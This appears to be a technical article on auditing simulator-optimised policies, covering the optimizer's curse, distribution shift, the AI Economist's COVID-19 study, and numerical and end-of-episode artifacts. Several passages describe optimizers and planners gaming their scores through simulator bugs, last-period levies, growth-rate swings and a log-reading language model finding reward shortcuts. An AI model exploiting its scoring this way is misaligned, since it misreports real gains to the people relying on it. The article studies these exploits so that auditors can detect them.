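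Ben-Haim objects that it is unclear where the prior should come from, and he proposes a method that doesn't need one. He asks how large the errors could be, in units of the policy's own error size, before the policy fell below a minimum acceptable value q. For a single policy, this margin is (V − q)/t. If the minimum is no loss of welfare, the radical policy above has a margin of 1.5 and the cautious one a margin of 4. But the result depends on the chosen minimum. If the government insists on a gain of 5%, only the radical policy has any margin.

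A government could also estimate s, t and h from earlier decisions. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö did this for 5,610 highway contracts that California's transport department awarded between 2000 and 2014, usually to the lowest bidder. The winning bids came to $24.88 billion and the final costs to $27.65 billion. They attribute 67% of the overrun to selecting low bids and 24% to a general tendency to bid too low. The 24% figure is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0 to 45%) because they could estimate the general tendency only from the 131 projects with a single bidder.

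Planners should keep the scores of the policies they reject, because a record of adopted policies alone would mislead them about how much of the disappointment comes from a general overestimate. In one of Vilkkumaa and Liesiö's simulated tests, the true share was 44%. Ordinary regression on the selected options put it at 100%, while a method that also used the estimates for rejected options put it at 49%.

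For simulator exploits, the formula's weakest assumption is the normal distribution. Under that assumption, shrinkage corrects for ordinary errors but corrects far too little for rare, large ones. With s at 1% and t at 2%, a score of 30% shrinks to 6%, which still looks excellent. But if one policy in a thousand triggers a bug that adds 30%, and real gains above 5% almost never occur, then a score of 30% is nearly certain to come from the bug.

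### Corrections that need no prior

Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, in *Inference on Winners*, develop frequentist corrections, which treat the true gain as a fixed unknown number and ask how the winning score would vary if the scoring were repeated. One of them takes into account that a winning score must have exceeded the runner-up's. For independent normal errors of known standard deviation t, the corrected gain μ solves

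Q((V − μ)/t) / Q((c − μ)/t) = 1/2

Here V is the winner's score, c is the runner-up's score, and Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. The solution is median-unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions it is too high as often as it is too low.

When t is 2% and the winning policy scores 5%, the corrected gain is 4.4% if the runner-up scores 3%. It falls to 1.6% if the runner-up scores 4.3%, which is typical when all 100 policies are equally good. If the runner-up scores 4.9%, the formula returns about −23%. That figure shouldn't be taken literally, because a near-tie provides very little information about how good the winner is, which makes the estimate very unstable.

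A simultaneous bound avoids this instability. In 95% of searches over 100 policies, no error exceeds 3.28 standard deviations, or 6.6% of welfare. Subtracting that from the winning score of 5% leaves a lower bound of −1.6%, so the score is compatible with no gain. Andrews and colleagues also combine the two approaches in hybrid intervals, which keep the conditional method's precision when the winner is clear and limit the interval's width when the top scores are close.

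All these calculations require knowing the size of the errors. An auditor can measure the part caused by randomness in the simulation by comparing runs, but can't determine from the simulator alone how far it is wrong about people.

### Simulation optimization bias

Robotics engineers train a control policy in simulation and then run it on a machine. In *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) use the optimizer's curse to decide when to stop training. They sample many simulators, which differ in physical quantities such as mass, friction and delay, rather than relying on one.

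Let J(θ) be the average score of policy θ over the whole family, and Ĵ_n(θ) its average over n simulators drawn from it. The simulation optimization bias is

b = E[max_θ Ĵ_n(θ)] − max_θ J(θ) ≥ 0

The bias can't be negative, because the highest sample score is always at least the sample score of the truly best policy, and that score equals max J on average. The bias shrinks as n grows, since a policy that must do well in many simulators can gain less by exploiting the peculiarities of a few.

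This bias compares the winning score with the value of the best possible policy. The planner's actual disappointment is larger, because the policy it chose may be worse than the best one. Muratore and colleagues call that second shortfall the optimality gap. For a candidate policy θ_c,

G(θ_c) = max_θ J(θ) − J(θ_c)

Nobody can compute this directly, because it involves infinitely many simulators and an unknown best policy. But the candidate's average shortfall against policies optimized for particular samples is an upper bound:

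G(θ_c) ≤ E[max_θ Ĵ_n(θ) − Ĵ_n(θ_c)]

The bound holds on average, but the shortfall in a single sample can be smaller than the true gap, as it was in some runs of the paper's toy example.

Under the stopping rule, the program trains a candidate policy on one set of simulators, then draws several new sets and trains a reference policy on each, starting from the candidate. In every new simulator, it runs the candidate and the reference under the same random conditions and records how much better the reference does. If the reference does worse, the program looks for a better one among the other references and records zero if it finds none. It then resamples these differences to calculate an upper confidence limit for their average. Training stops when this limit falls below a threshold the user has chosen; until then, the program starts again with more simulators.

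Muratore and colleagues tested the method on two machines, one that tilts a plate to centre a ball and one that moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Policies trained on a single simulator solved both tasks in simulation, but succeeded in only 2 of 40 trials with the real plate and none of 10 with the real cart. Policies trained on varied simulators mostly worked on both real machines. Some of these policies came from a rival method without the stopping rule, so the results are stronger evidence for varying the simulator than for the rule.

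The guarantee assumes that the real system belongs to the family of simulators. Muratore and colleagues say that nobody can ensure this. Every policy they tested did worse on the real cart than in simulation, which they attribute to unmodelled effects such as wear on a plastic gear. An economist could likewise draw a thousand tax simulators with different elasticities and obtain a very small bound, but if people can't move income abroad in any of them, the bound won't apply to a tax that drives income abroad.

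Two further limits matter for public policy. The gap is an average over the family, but a government faces one reality, where a policy that does well on average may do badly. The method also needs reference policies close to the best available. Reinforcement learning can't guarantee finding them, and references that all start from the candidate may remain stuck near it.

### Fresh seeds remove only the noise

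The error in a planner's score has two parts. Write

V = R + g + ε

As before, g is the transfer gap and R + g is simulated welfare, which now means the average over infinitely many runs. The last term, ε, is noise from the planner averaging only a limited number of runs. Changing the random seed, the number that starts the simulator's random-number generator, changes ε but not g.

To remove the noise, the auditor freezes the winning policy after the search and scores it again on seeds that the planner never used. The noise in the new scores had no part in the selection, so it averages zero. If noise caused all of the error in the example of 100 equally good policies, the winner's 5% gain would fall to about zero. If model error caused all of it, the gain would stay at 5%. If the two contributed equally to the variance, re-scoring would remove about 2.5 points and leave 2.5 points that are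 also false.

More simulation runs easily reduce the noise in the predicted gain. If ten runs per policy give noise of 2%, 1,000 runs of the winning policy reduce it to 0.2%. But the extra runs only measure simulated welfare more precisely, so a narrow interval around a predicted gain of 2.5% can make a policy look well established even if it is worthless in the real world.

The auditor must also use fresh seeds for every random part of the process. In simulators such as the AI Economist, where the agents learn, training is also random. If the auditor changes only the seeds of the final episodes, every run contains the same trained agents, with any odd behavior they learned. The auditor should therefore retrain the agents several times under the frozen policy, with a new seed each time. Retraining doesn't change the simulator's assumptions about tastes, skills and available actions, so later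 checks use independently built simulators.

The reserved seeds can correct for selection only once. A team that re-scores its ten best policies on them and reports the highest new score has run a second, smaller search, so it should score the winner again on unused seeds.

### Planners that query one simulator thousands of times

A planner usually chooses each new policy based on earlier scores. If it uses fresh seeds for each evaluation, the limit of √(2 log n) standard deviations still applies, because each new error is independent of the earlier ones. For 10,000 evaluations with noise of 2%, the noise in the best score averages at most 8.6%. The limit no longer holds if the planner reuses the same seeds, because each policy's error then stays fixed and the search can move step by step towards policies with larger errors.

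Model error, g, stays the same across evaluations, like a random seed that never changes. Each query gives the planner more information about g, and fresh seeds make that information more precise. An auditor therefore can't determine from the number of evaluations how much model error the winning policy's score contains.

Language models that rewrite policy code between scoring rounds complicate the correction further because they may receive much more than a score. In *LLM-Guided Heuristic Design from Simulation Traces* (Li and Li, 2026), a language model improves the rules that dispatch transport vehicles in a simulated factory. In each round, a manager model is given a detailed log of the current policy's worst run and suggests three or four changes, and other models write the code. The program scores each new version on ten runs with new seeds. The best version replaces the current policy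 if it beats that policy's stored score. In the best search, the score rose from 62.5 to 78.6 out of 100 within ten rounds.

The stored score is subject to the optimizer's curse. A policy that scores high by luck keeps that score, which inflates the reported result and can stop a better policy from replacing it. But the effect is probably small here. Li and Li found that 90% of the initial policy's runs fell within about 2 points of the mean, which implies a standard error of roughly 0.4 points for an average of ten runs. If the scores of all 40 or so candidates were similarly noisy, luck would add less than 1 point to a gain of 16.

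Li and Li also froze the best policy and compared it with three conventional ones on 100 new seeds. It beat all three on every seed, with a median lead of more than 14 points over each. This is convincing evidence of a real improvement inside the simulator. Part of the lead came from controlling when the vehicles recharge, which the conventional policies could not do.

The recharging rule also shows a kind of error that testing on fresh seeds doesn't detect. The score gives a 9% weight to the share of charging that vehicles begin voluntarily, before their batteries run out. The first successful revision sent idle vehicles with low batteries to recharge. A policy could gain up to 9 points this way even if the factory produced nothing extra, and it would gain them again on every new seed. Li and Li's search tried only tens of candidates. A search over thousands would have many more chances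 to find ways to raise the score like this, and a language model that reads the simulator's logs can look for them directly.

### Reporting a corrected gain

An auditor can turn a planner's headline figure into a corrected gain in five steps:

1. Before the search, set aside a block of random seeds that the planner will never use. Record every policy it scores, including the rejected ones, with the number of runs and the spread between them.
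2. Freeze the winner. Retrain the agents under it and under the status quo policy, run both on the reserved seeds, and average the difference. Using the same seeds for both cancels much of the noise they share. Suppose that a gain of 5% in the search falls to 3%, with a standard error of 0.2%.
3. If new runs cost too much, estimate the noise from the recorded spread and correct the search score by shrinkage or by one of the frequentist methods. Do not apply these noise corrections to a score from reserved seeds, which no longer contains the selection error they remove.
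4. Shrink the re-scored gain for model error, with s and t taken from past forecasts and outcomes where they exist. If real gains average zero and have a standard deviation of 1%, the 3% becomes 1.5% for a model error of 1%, 0.6% for a model error of 2% and 0.2% for a model error of 4%.
5. Publish the search score, the number of policies scored, the re-scored gain with its standard error, and the corrected gain with the assumptions behind it. A model error of 2% leaves a standard deviation of 0.9% around the corrected gain of 0.6%, so even a loss would be unsurprising.

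Few governments will have enough past forecasts to estimate the model error in step 4. The rest should report the whole range from 0.2% to 1.5%, and a trial on real people may be the only way to narrow it.

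## Checking whether the policy takes the simulator outside the data it was fitted to

Re-scoring a policy on fresh seeds removes the noise but not the simulator's model error. That error is likely to be largest outside the calibrated range, meaning the policies and conditions in the data used to fit the simulator. An auditor needs only the historical data and the simulator to check whether a policy leaves this range.

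### How a policy changes the states people reach

A policy can leave the calibrated range through its own settings, such as a tax rate that no government in the data has charged, or through its effects. Suppose a reform holds the top tax rate at its historical maximum for ten years, when no past government held it there for more than one. Simulated households run down their savings, and by the sixth year many have less wealth than any household in the survey data. The simulator still predicts how much they work and spend, but no observation constrains those predictions.

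Machine-learning researchers use the term "distribution shift" for this mismatch between the data and the situations a model has to predict. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), a tutorial on learning policies from recorded data alone, explains that it occurs because a new policy leads to new states and because optimizing for a high score steers the policy toward the model's errors.

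Small errors can grow quickly once a simulation leaves the data. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with behavioural cloning, the method that Mi and colleagues used for their simulated households. If a cloned decision rule makes a mistake with probability ε in states like those in the data, the best general guarantee is at most about H²ε mistakes over H steps, because one mistake can lead to an unfamiliar state where the rule keeps making more. Training the rule on the states its own decisions lead to as well would improve the guarantee to about Hε. For 100 monthly decisions and an error rate of 0.1%, these limits are about 10 mistakes and 0.1 mistakes.

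The tutorial also gives a bound on how far a policy's real value can fall below its value in a learned model:

J_real ≥ J_sim − [2γr(e + 2d)/(1 − γ)² + 4rd/(1 − γ)]

Here r is the largest reward per step, γ is the discount factor, e is the model's average prediction error where it has data, and d is the largest difference between the new and old policies' action probabilities. With r = 1 and γ = 0.9, the highest possible score is 10. If e is 0.01 and the policy does not change, the real score is at most 1.8 below the simulated one. If d is 0.01, the bound allows a shortfall of 5.8. If d is 0.1, it allows 41.8, which is more than the highest possible score, so the bound guarantees nothing. The actual shortfall may be much smaller, but a model's accuracy on past data stops guaranteeing real performance after quite a small change of policy.

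### A worked example with an 80% tax

Suppose that a planner chooses a flat tax rate t to raise as much revenue as possible. Its simulator predicts average income as

z(t) = (1 − t)^0.25

Simulated revenue is t(1 − t)^0.25, where t is the tax rate and the exponent is the elasticity of income from the Saez formula. The designers estimated this elasticity from years in which the tax rate was between 20% and 40%. Simulated revenue peaks at t = 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%, so the planner recommends that rate and predicts 95% more revenue than at the status quo rate of 30%.

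Now suppose that the formula is exactly right up to 40%, but that above 40% people find it worthwhile to move income abroad or stop working overtime, and the exponent becomes 1. Income does not jump at 40%, so above that rate real income is

z(t) = 0.6^0.25 × (1 − t)/0.6

In the table, income and revenue at the status quo rate are both 100.

| Tax rate | Simulated income | Real income | Simulated revenue | Real revenue |
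|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 103 | 103 | 69 | 69 |
| 30% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 40% | 96 | 96 | 128 | 128 |
| 50% | 92 | 80 | 153 | 134 |
| 60% | 87 | 64 | 174 | 128 |
| 70% | 81 | 48 | 189 | 112 |
| 80% | 73 | 32 | 195 | 86 |

At a rate of 80%, real revenue falls by about 14%, so the transfer gap is 109 points. The recommended rate and the status quo rate therefore form a harmful value inversion. Any rate above about 75% loses revenue.

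A planner confined to the fitted range would have chosen a 40% rate and raised revenue by 28%. The best rate in reality is 50%, which raises revenue by 34%. That rate is outside the fitted range, so being outside it doesn't by itself make a policy bad. But most of the available gain was inside the range, where the simulator's prediction was correct.

### Plots, overlap and distance

The auditor should plot the proposed policy against every policy in the data. In the tax example, the plot would show a recommended rate of 80% and no observation above 40%. The auditor should also plot the states that simulated people reach, such as their income, wealth and unemployment. Simulated income at the 80% rate is 73, while the lowest income in the data is 96.

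Such plots can miss new combinations. The tax rates in a schedule may each fall within the historical range for their bracket even though no government has ever used them together. The order and duration of policies matter too, as with the top rate held for ten years.

A more exact check measures overlap. For each state s and action a, it compares how often they occur under the new policy and in the data:

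w(s, a) = (frequency under the new policy) / (frequency in the data)

Statisticians use this ratio to reweight recorded outcomes to represent the new policy. If the new policy reaches a state and action that never occur in the data, the denominator is zero and reweighting cannot fill the gap. If the ratio is finite but varies widely across observations, a few observations carry nearly all the weight. The effective number of observations is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the ratio for each observation and the sums run over the data.

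Suppose 900 of 1,000 observations come from times of low unemployment and 100 from times of high unemployment, and the new policy would reverse these proportions. The weights are then 1/9 and 9, and the effective sample size is only about 123.

The auditor can count past states in the data but must rely on the simulator to predict the states the new policy would produce. At a tax rate of 80%, simulated income falls to 73 but real income falls to 32, so the simulator underestimates how far the policy would take people from the conditions in the data. Good overlap between the simulated states and the data is therefore weaker evidence that the policy is safe than poor overlap is that it is risky. Good overlap also doesn't show what effect taxes have. If past governments raised taxes only in booms, the data may cover high rates well and still make them look harmless.

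With many variables, an auditor can seldom compute the ratio and may use a distance score instead. The Mahalanobis distance, for instance, measures how many standard deviations a point lies from the average of the data, allowing for correlations between variables. If past tax rates were spread evenly between 20% and 40%, their average is 30% and their standard deviation is 5.8 percentage points, so a rate of 50% has a distance of 3.5 and a rate of 80% has a distance of 8.7.

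Distance measures how unusual a policy is, which may have little to do with how wrong the simulator is about it. A policy gets a high score if it makes a large change to something that does not affect behaviour. The score would also miss a small change that crosses a threshold, for example if people started moving their money abroad at a tax rate of 41%.

### Comparing models that fit equally well

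An auditor can also fit several models, called an ensemble, to the same data and compare their predictions for the new policy. The models should agree where the data determine the answer but may differ elsewhere, so disagreement is a warning that the prediction depends on something other than the data.

Experiments with simulated robots can test how well an ensemble's disagreement warns of error, because researchers can check each prediction against the robot simulator that produced the data. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained ensembles on recorded movements and compared their disagreement with their true errors. On recordings made under other policies, the rank correlation was 0.82 for a two-legged runner and 0.79 for a one-legged hopper, on a scale where 0 means disagreement is uninformative and 1 means it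 ranks the errors perfectly.

Lu and colleagues then optimized policies inside the models with no penalty for uncertainty, and picked the five whose value the models overestimated most. In the situations these policies produced, the correlation fell to 0.61 for the runner but stayed at 0.79 for the hopper. This test is more relevant to an auditor, who always examines a policy that an optimizer has selected. An earlier paper, *COMBO* (2021), found that a related measure, the largest variance predicted by any member of the ensemble, did not accurately predict model error on two tasks that required generalizing beyond the data.

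Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, found a sharper decline in the correlation between models' disagreement and their error. For five models of a running robot, the rank correlation was 0.678 when the actions resembled those of a policy trained for the task. Under random actions, it was 0.027, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Vakalis also tested whether adding a distance score would help. An equal mixture of the two scores ranked errors slightly better than disagreement alone in the models used to develop it, but slightly worse in two other kinds of model. In those two, disagreement alone had correlations with error of 0.776 and 0.417, and distance alone had 0.521 and 0.140. All these tests used one robot task, so a better distance score may exist for economic data. But the results suggest that an auditor should not trust such a score until it has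 predicted errors in the kind of simulator under audit.

The members of an ensemble can make similar wrong predictions because they share an assumption. In the tax example, suppose that refitting the simulator to different samples of the data gives exponents between 0.23 and 0.27. The predicted revenue gain at an 80% tax rate then ranges from 90% to 100%. These predictions are close to each other but all wrong, because every member has a constant exponent.

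The ensemble should therefore include models of different forms. A straight line drawn through income at tax rates of 20% and 40% matches the fitted curve to within 0.2% everywhere between them. It predicts a revenue gain of about 119% at 80%, and it puts the best tax rate at 100%, where it predicts that people would still earn three quarters of their present income. A model in which behaviour changes at 40% fits the data perfectly and predicts a revenue loss at 80%. This range of predictions shows that the data do not determine the effect of an 80% tax. But an ensemble can only show disagreement among the models that somebody thought to include.

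### The AI Economist's COVID-19 policies

The tax example is invented, but Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues at Salesforce and Harvard applied the AI Economist to real data in *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021). They used it to search for better responses to COVID-19 in the United States. In their simulation, the planner was the federal government, which chose a daily payment of up to $55 per person. The agents were the governments of the 50 states and Washington, D.C., which set the strictness of their public-health restrictions on a ten-level scale. The researchers trained the planner and all the agents with reinforcement learning.

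Trott and colleagues fitted two relationships to data for each state:

- The transmission rate of the virus is a straight-line function of how strict the restrictions were 29 days earlier. They chose that delay because it gave the strongest correlation.
- Unemployment depends on past increases and decreases in strictness, with effects that fade over time.

They estimated both from data up to November 2020, used December to tune the method, and kept January to April 2021 for testing. In 2020, under the real policies, the simulator explained 80% of the variation in unemployment and 39% of the variation in deaths. In the test months, it explained 54% and 35%.

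The learned policies were stricter than the real ones at the start of the pandemic and relaxed sooner. In the simulation, they led to considerably fewer deaths and somewhat higher average unemployment. Federal welfare, a weighted combination of health and economic output, rose by 4.7%, and welfare rose in 33 of the 51 states. The policies could not change abruptly because a state had to wait 28 days between changes and the federal government could revise its payments only every 90 days.

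The learned policy differed most from real policy in its payments. The federal government paid out $630 billion, whereas under the learned policy it would have paid $35 billion on average, about one eighteenth as much. When the researchers quadrupled the weight of health relative to the economy in the federal objective, payments under the learned policy rose to $4.4 trillion, seven times the real amount.

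The simulator has no fitted estimate of how people respond to payments of any size. Each dollar paid adds a dollar to a state's output, and the federal government bears the borrowing cost. Payments affect infections and unemployment only by changing how strict the states choose to be. The simulator therefore cannot represent sick people returning to work because payments were cut by 94%, or people working less because trillions were paid out. The learned policies may still be good, but the data provide almost no evidence about the payments they set.

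The restrictions are a less clear case. The ten levels cover the whole scale of real policies, so a plot of levels would show good overlap, but their timing changed. In the simulator, a given level always has the same effect on transmission, whereas real people may comply less with a second lockdown than with the first. Trott and colleagues acknowledge this and say their model extrapolates to pandemic situations that nobody has observed.

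To test robustness, they multiplied the fitted effect of restrictions on transmission by factors from 0.85 to 1.15 and the fitted effect on unemployment by factors from 0.5 to 1.5, then ran the learned and real policies under each combination. The learned policies did better in most cases, but not when both effects were far from their fitted values.

This test varies the size of a response but not its form. In every version, transmission depends linearly on restrictions 29 days earlier, with no fatigue or response to payments. The tax simulator would pass the same kind of test. When its exponent is multiplied by factors from 0.5 to 1.5, the predicted revenue gain at 80% stays between 67% and 128%, but the real effect is a loss of 14%. A range of 15% either way also looks narrow for transmission, given how little of the variation in deaths the simulator explained. Trott and colleagues call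 their work a proof of concept and do not endorse using the learned policies.

### Why a good fit to history says little about untried policies

The 2021 test in the COVID-19 study shows that the simulator could forecast later months under the real policies, but it can't show what would have happened under policies that no state followed. The researchers note that they have no data to rule out a spurious correlation between restrictions and outcomes. For example, if people stayed at home out of fear just as governments imposed restrictions, the simulator's estimate of the restrictions' effect would include the effect of fear, and the simulator would still fit the data well.

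Very different models can also fit the same history. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) shows this with the standard epidemic model, in which people move from susceptible to infected to recovered. Versions with identical fits to early data predicted peak infections that differed by orders of magnitude.

The reason is that early growth depends only on the difference between the infection rate and the recovery rate. Suppose that one disease has an infection rate of 1.1 per day and lasts one day on average, so that its recovery rate is 1. Another has an infection rate of 0.12 and lasts 50 days, so that its recovery rate is 0.02. Cases of both initially grow by about 10% a day. But the peak depends on the ratio of the two rates, ρ. The largest share of the population infected at one time is

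1 − (1 + ln ρ)/ρ

This is 0.4% for the first disease (ρ = 1.1) and 53% for the second (ρ = 6). A study of how long patients stay infectious would distinguish the two, but more precise counts of early cases would not.

A simulator can predict the planner's score accurately and still lead to policies that fail. Vakalis examined five sizes of one published world model on a running task. All five predicted rewards with similarly small errors, but their errors in predicting how actions move the robot varied widely. Policies planned with the models did worse as those errors grew (rank correlation −0.90). The largest model was among the best at predicting reward but the worst at predicting the effects of actions, and its real performance collapsed. Five related models on one task are weak evidence for a general rule, but the same risk applies to policy simulators tuned to reproduce past output or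 inequality.

A harder test withholds a whole policy from the fitting data as well as a period of time. An auditor could refit the tax simulator to years with rates from 20% to 30%, then use it to predict income at 40%. This would expose many bad simulators, but the one in the example would pass because its formula is correct for rates up to 40%. Continually recalibrating on data from the policy in force does not help either. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) points out that such data contain no outcomes for untried actions, so they cannot reveal changes in those outcomes.

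### When structural assumptions justify extrapolation

Simulators can still make useful predictions about new policies when the relationships that matter do not depend on the policy. *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Amazon, using two past deployments of new rules for ordering stock. One covered about 20,000 products for a year, and the other covered about 100,000 for three months.

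The researchers' simulator replays recorded demand, prices and delivery times, and calculates how stock would have changed under different orders. Tomorrow's stock is today's stock plus deliveries minus sales, and sales cannot exceed the stock available. These accounting rules hold under any ordering policy. The researchers trained a program to forecast total deliveries using simulated runs of the new policy, and trained the same program on real data from earlier policies for comparison.

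The program trained in simulation forecast real outcomes better than the program trained on historical data. Two weeks ahead, its average error was 11.7% in the first deployment, compared with 14.8% for the other program. In the second, the errors were 15.3% and 27.8%. The 95% intervals overlap in both cases, though only slightly in the second. The simulation-trained program had the lower average error at every horizon in both deployments. A simulator with the right structure can therefore be a better guide to a new policy than real data from old policies.

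Even here, Wang and colleagues found that the simulator matched reality better for products that had run under the new policy than for products under the old one. It explained 92% of the variation in weekly sales per product, which follow closely from recorded demand and available stock, but only 24% of the variation in order quantities.

An auditor can apply the same distinction to a policy simulator by listing the relationships behind the predicted gain and asking why each should hold under the new policy. Accounting identities and physical limits, such as the number of hours in a day, extrapolate safely. A biological quantity measured separately, such as how long patients stay infectious, may also carry over. An assumption that the policy doesn't affect a variable needs its own justification. For example, Amazon's simulator assumes that ordering rules don't change demand, which is reasonable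 in the short run but could fail if customers left after repeatedly finding products out of stock.

In the tax example, revenue equals the rate times taxable income whether the rate is 30% or 80%. There is no similar reason to expect the exponent to hold at 80%, because it summarizes choices people made when they kept at least 60% of what they earned. More years of data at 30% would only make the exponent more precise in the range where it is already right. Data from a comparable country with a 60% tax could show that the exponent changes at higher rates.

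## Testing for numerical and end-of-episode artifacts

Even when a policy stays inside the calibrated range, its gain can come from how the simulator handles time and numbers. These artifacts don't depend on how people behave, so an auditor can find them without any data on people, by rerunning the simulator with a different episode length, time step or numerical precision. The results are also unusually easy to interpret, because a gain that disappears at higher numerical precision came from numerical error.

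The best-documented examples come from other fields. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes about evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly copy the best-scoring candidates with random changes. Several of these algorithms exploited simulator bugs. The collection can't show how common such exploits are, because the editors picked the most striking of 90 submissions. Its cases come from simulated creatures, robots, games and engineering, and none involves a planner that sets public policy.

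The AI Economist papers document the related problems of tax gaming by agents and instability when the planner and agents learn together. The planner exploits in this section are either constructed examples or follow from a simulator's published formulas.

### The last period

Suppose households earn 100 a year from work and have savings of 200 invested in firms at a 10% annual return. They spend all their income and leave their savings alone. The planner's score is total spending over ten years, which comes to 1,200. At the end of one year, the planner can take half the savings and hand the money out to be spent. This adds 100 to spending immediately and removes 10 from every later year, because the money no longer earns a return.

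A levy at the end of year 10 raises the score by 8.3% and costs nothing, because the simulation stops before any returns are lost. If the simulation ran for 30 years, the same levy would lose 200 in returns over the extra 20 years, and total spending would fall by 100. The error does not depend on how households react, though the real loss would be larger if they saved less afterwards.

Lehman and colleagues describe a similar case from 1994, when Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures to move across land. He scored each creature by its average speed over ten simulated seconds. The highest-scoring creatures were tall and rigid and fell over, some with a somersault. A single fall was enough to score well because the test was so short. Sims prevented this by letting each creature settle before he measured its speed.

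In a policy simulator, an end-of-episode artifact appears as a sharp change in the policy near the end of the run, or as a gain that arises mostly there. The auditor can test for it by continuing the simulation after the planner's last decision and including the later years in the score. The planner can also train on runs of random length. If each year has a 5% chance of being the last, an average of 19 years follow a levy, so a levy that gains 100 and costs 10 in each later year costs 190 in total. With a 10% chance, only nine years follow on average, and the same levy still appears to gain 10. The random runs must therefore be long compared with the time a policy's costs take to arrive.

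Removing the date from the planner's inputs may not be enough, because the AI Economist's planner has a memory and could count the tax years. Coins left at step 1,000 also count towards the agents' utility, but unsold wood and stone do not, so agents have no reason to gather materials that they can't use before the end. An auditor should therefore check whether the planner still has its advantage when the final tax year is excluded.

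### Discounted changes in welfare

At each step t, the AI Economist rewards its planner with the change in welfare, W, since the previous step, discounted by γ^t. Over a run of H steps, the planner maximizes

J = W_0 + Σ γ^t (W_t − W_(t−1)), summed from t = 1 to H

If γ is 1, everything except the last term cancels and J equals final welfare, W_H, as Zheng and colleagues noted in the first version of their paper in 2020. If γ is below 1, the cancellation is incomplete. Welfare at each step before the last enters once with weight γ^t and once with weight −γ^(t+1), which leaves (1 − γ)γ^t. Therefore

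J = γ^H W_H + (1 − γ) Σ γ^t W_t, summed from t = 0 to H − 1

The weights add up to 1, so the planner maximizes a weighted average of welfare over the whole run. Zheng and colleagues used γ = 0.998 and H = 1,000 in the 2021 version. These settings give final welfare a weight of 13.5%, less than the 18.1% for the first tax year.

This can reverse the order of two policies. Suppose welfare starts at zero under both. One policy raises it steadily to 80 by the middle of the run and then holds it there, while the other raises it steadily to 100 by the end. The first has a discounted score of 50.5 and the second 43.2, so the planner selects the policy that leaves people worse off at the end.

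Discounting is legitimate if the government values early welfare more, but a factor of 0.998 per step cuts the value of a gain by 18% for each tax year of delay. An auditor should ask whether anyone chose that rate as a judgement about welfare or only to make training easier. The auditor can test whether the discount matters by computing undiscounted final welfare for every candidate policy and checking whether the ranking changes. The auditor can also retrain the planner with γ = 0.9998, which raises the weight of final welfare to 82% of its undiscounted value.

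That change should go together with a longer horizon. When γ is 0.998, a jump in welfare at the last step counts for only 13.5% of its size. Discounting therefore discourages last-minute levies, and reducing it makes them more attractive.

Rewards based on growth have a different flaw, which appears even without discounting. *TaxAI* (Mi, Xia and colleagues, 2024) simulates taxation with up to 10,000 households, and one possible reward for its planner is the yearly growth rate of output. If output falls from 100 to 50 and then returns to 100, the growth rates of −50% and +100% add up to +50%, although the economy has gained nothing. A planner could therefore earn reward by making output swing, perhaps by alternating high and low taxes on work. This exploit is inferred from the formula and was not observed in TaxAI. Replacing the growth rate with the change in the logarithm of output removes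 the flaw, because those changes add up to the logarithm of the ratio of final to initial output.

### Agents that have not finished adapting

When planner and agents learn together, the planner can exploit the agents' slow adaptation. Suppose income is 100 at a tax rate of 30%, and would fall to 55 at a rate of 50% once agents had fully adapted. Revenue would then fall from 30 to 27.5. But if the agents close only a tenth of the remaining gap in each round of training, revenue starts at 50 and stays above 30 for 20 rounds. A planner that learns from those rounds learns to favor the higher rate. It may even learn to keep changing the rates so that the agents never fully adapt.

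Zheng and colleagues gave their agents a head start over the planner and a learning rate three times as high. For each batch of experience, they also updated the agents' network 40 times and the planner's four times. They reported in 2020 that both had converged to stable policies. But scores can also be stable when agents have stopped learning before finding their best response. The published scores are averages over the last 3,000 episodes of joint training, when training still rewarded some randomness in the agents' choices.

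Training fresh agents under both the frozen policy and the status quo is a better test, and it also removes training noise. If the policy's gain shrinks, the original agents had probably not adapted fully.

Training from scratch can also raise a false alarm. Many actions in Gather-Trade-Build carry a labour penalty and few earn income, so an untrained agent can learn that doing nothing is best. Zheng and colleagues avoided this by phasing in the labour penalty, and later by gradually raising the maximum tax rate from 10%. An auditor who skips these steps may get idle agents and wrongly attribute their idleness to the tax.

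The auditor can tell the two explanations apart by holding the policy and all agents but one fixed, then training that one agent further. If the agent can raise its utility considerably, the population had not converged. The auditor should repeat this test for agents at several skill levels, because a planner may gain mainly from the slow response of high earners.

### The size of the time step

Many simulators approximate continuous change with discrete steps. The simplest method, the Euler method, holds the current rate of change constant for the whole step. Suppose an epidemic simulator uses three-day steps, and a testing programme isolates infected people at a rate r per day. If we ignore new infections, the Euler method leaves a share 1 − 3r of them unisolated after one step, while the exact share is e^(−3r). At r = 0.1, the two are close, at 70% and 74%. At r = 1/3, the simulator isolates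 everyone within three days, although 37% should still be unisolated.

| Time step | Share still at large after three days, at r = 1/3 |
|---|---|
| 3 days | 0% |
| 1.5 days | 25.0% |
| 0.75 days | 31.6% |
| 0.375 days | 34.4% |
| Exact answer | 36.8% |

A planner that searches over testing programmes would find that spending just enough to reach r = 1/3 ends the simulated epidemic immediately. The auditor can expose this artifact by repeatedly halving the time step and rescoring the frozen policy until the score stops changing.

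Optimizers have exploited time steps in simulated physics. In another of Sims's experiments that Lehman and colleagues recount, swimming creatures twitched small body parts so fast that the Euler method's errors added up to free energy, which drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. Cheney and colleagues built a soft-robot simulator that used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells, the lowest of which sank into the ground between steps. The simulator pushed those cells back up, which made the robots vibrate and drift quickly along. Cheney's team raised the minimum body size, increased the damping on contact with the ground and changed how the simulator calculated the time step.

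In effect, the soft robots could choose their own time step. A policy simulator has the same weakness if it takes longer steps when the economy looks calm, because the planner's choices then affect how accurately it is scored. The auditor should use the same short time step for every policy.

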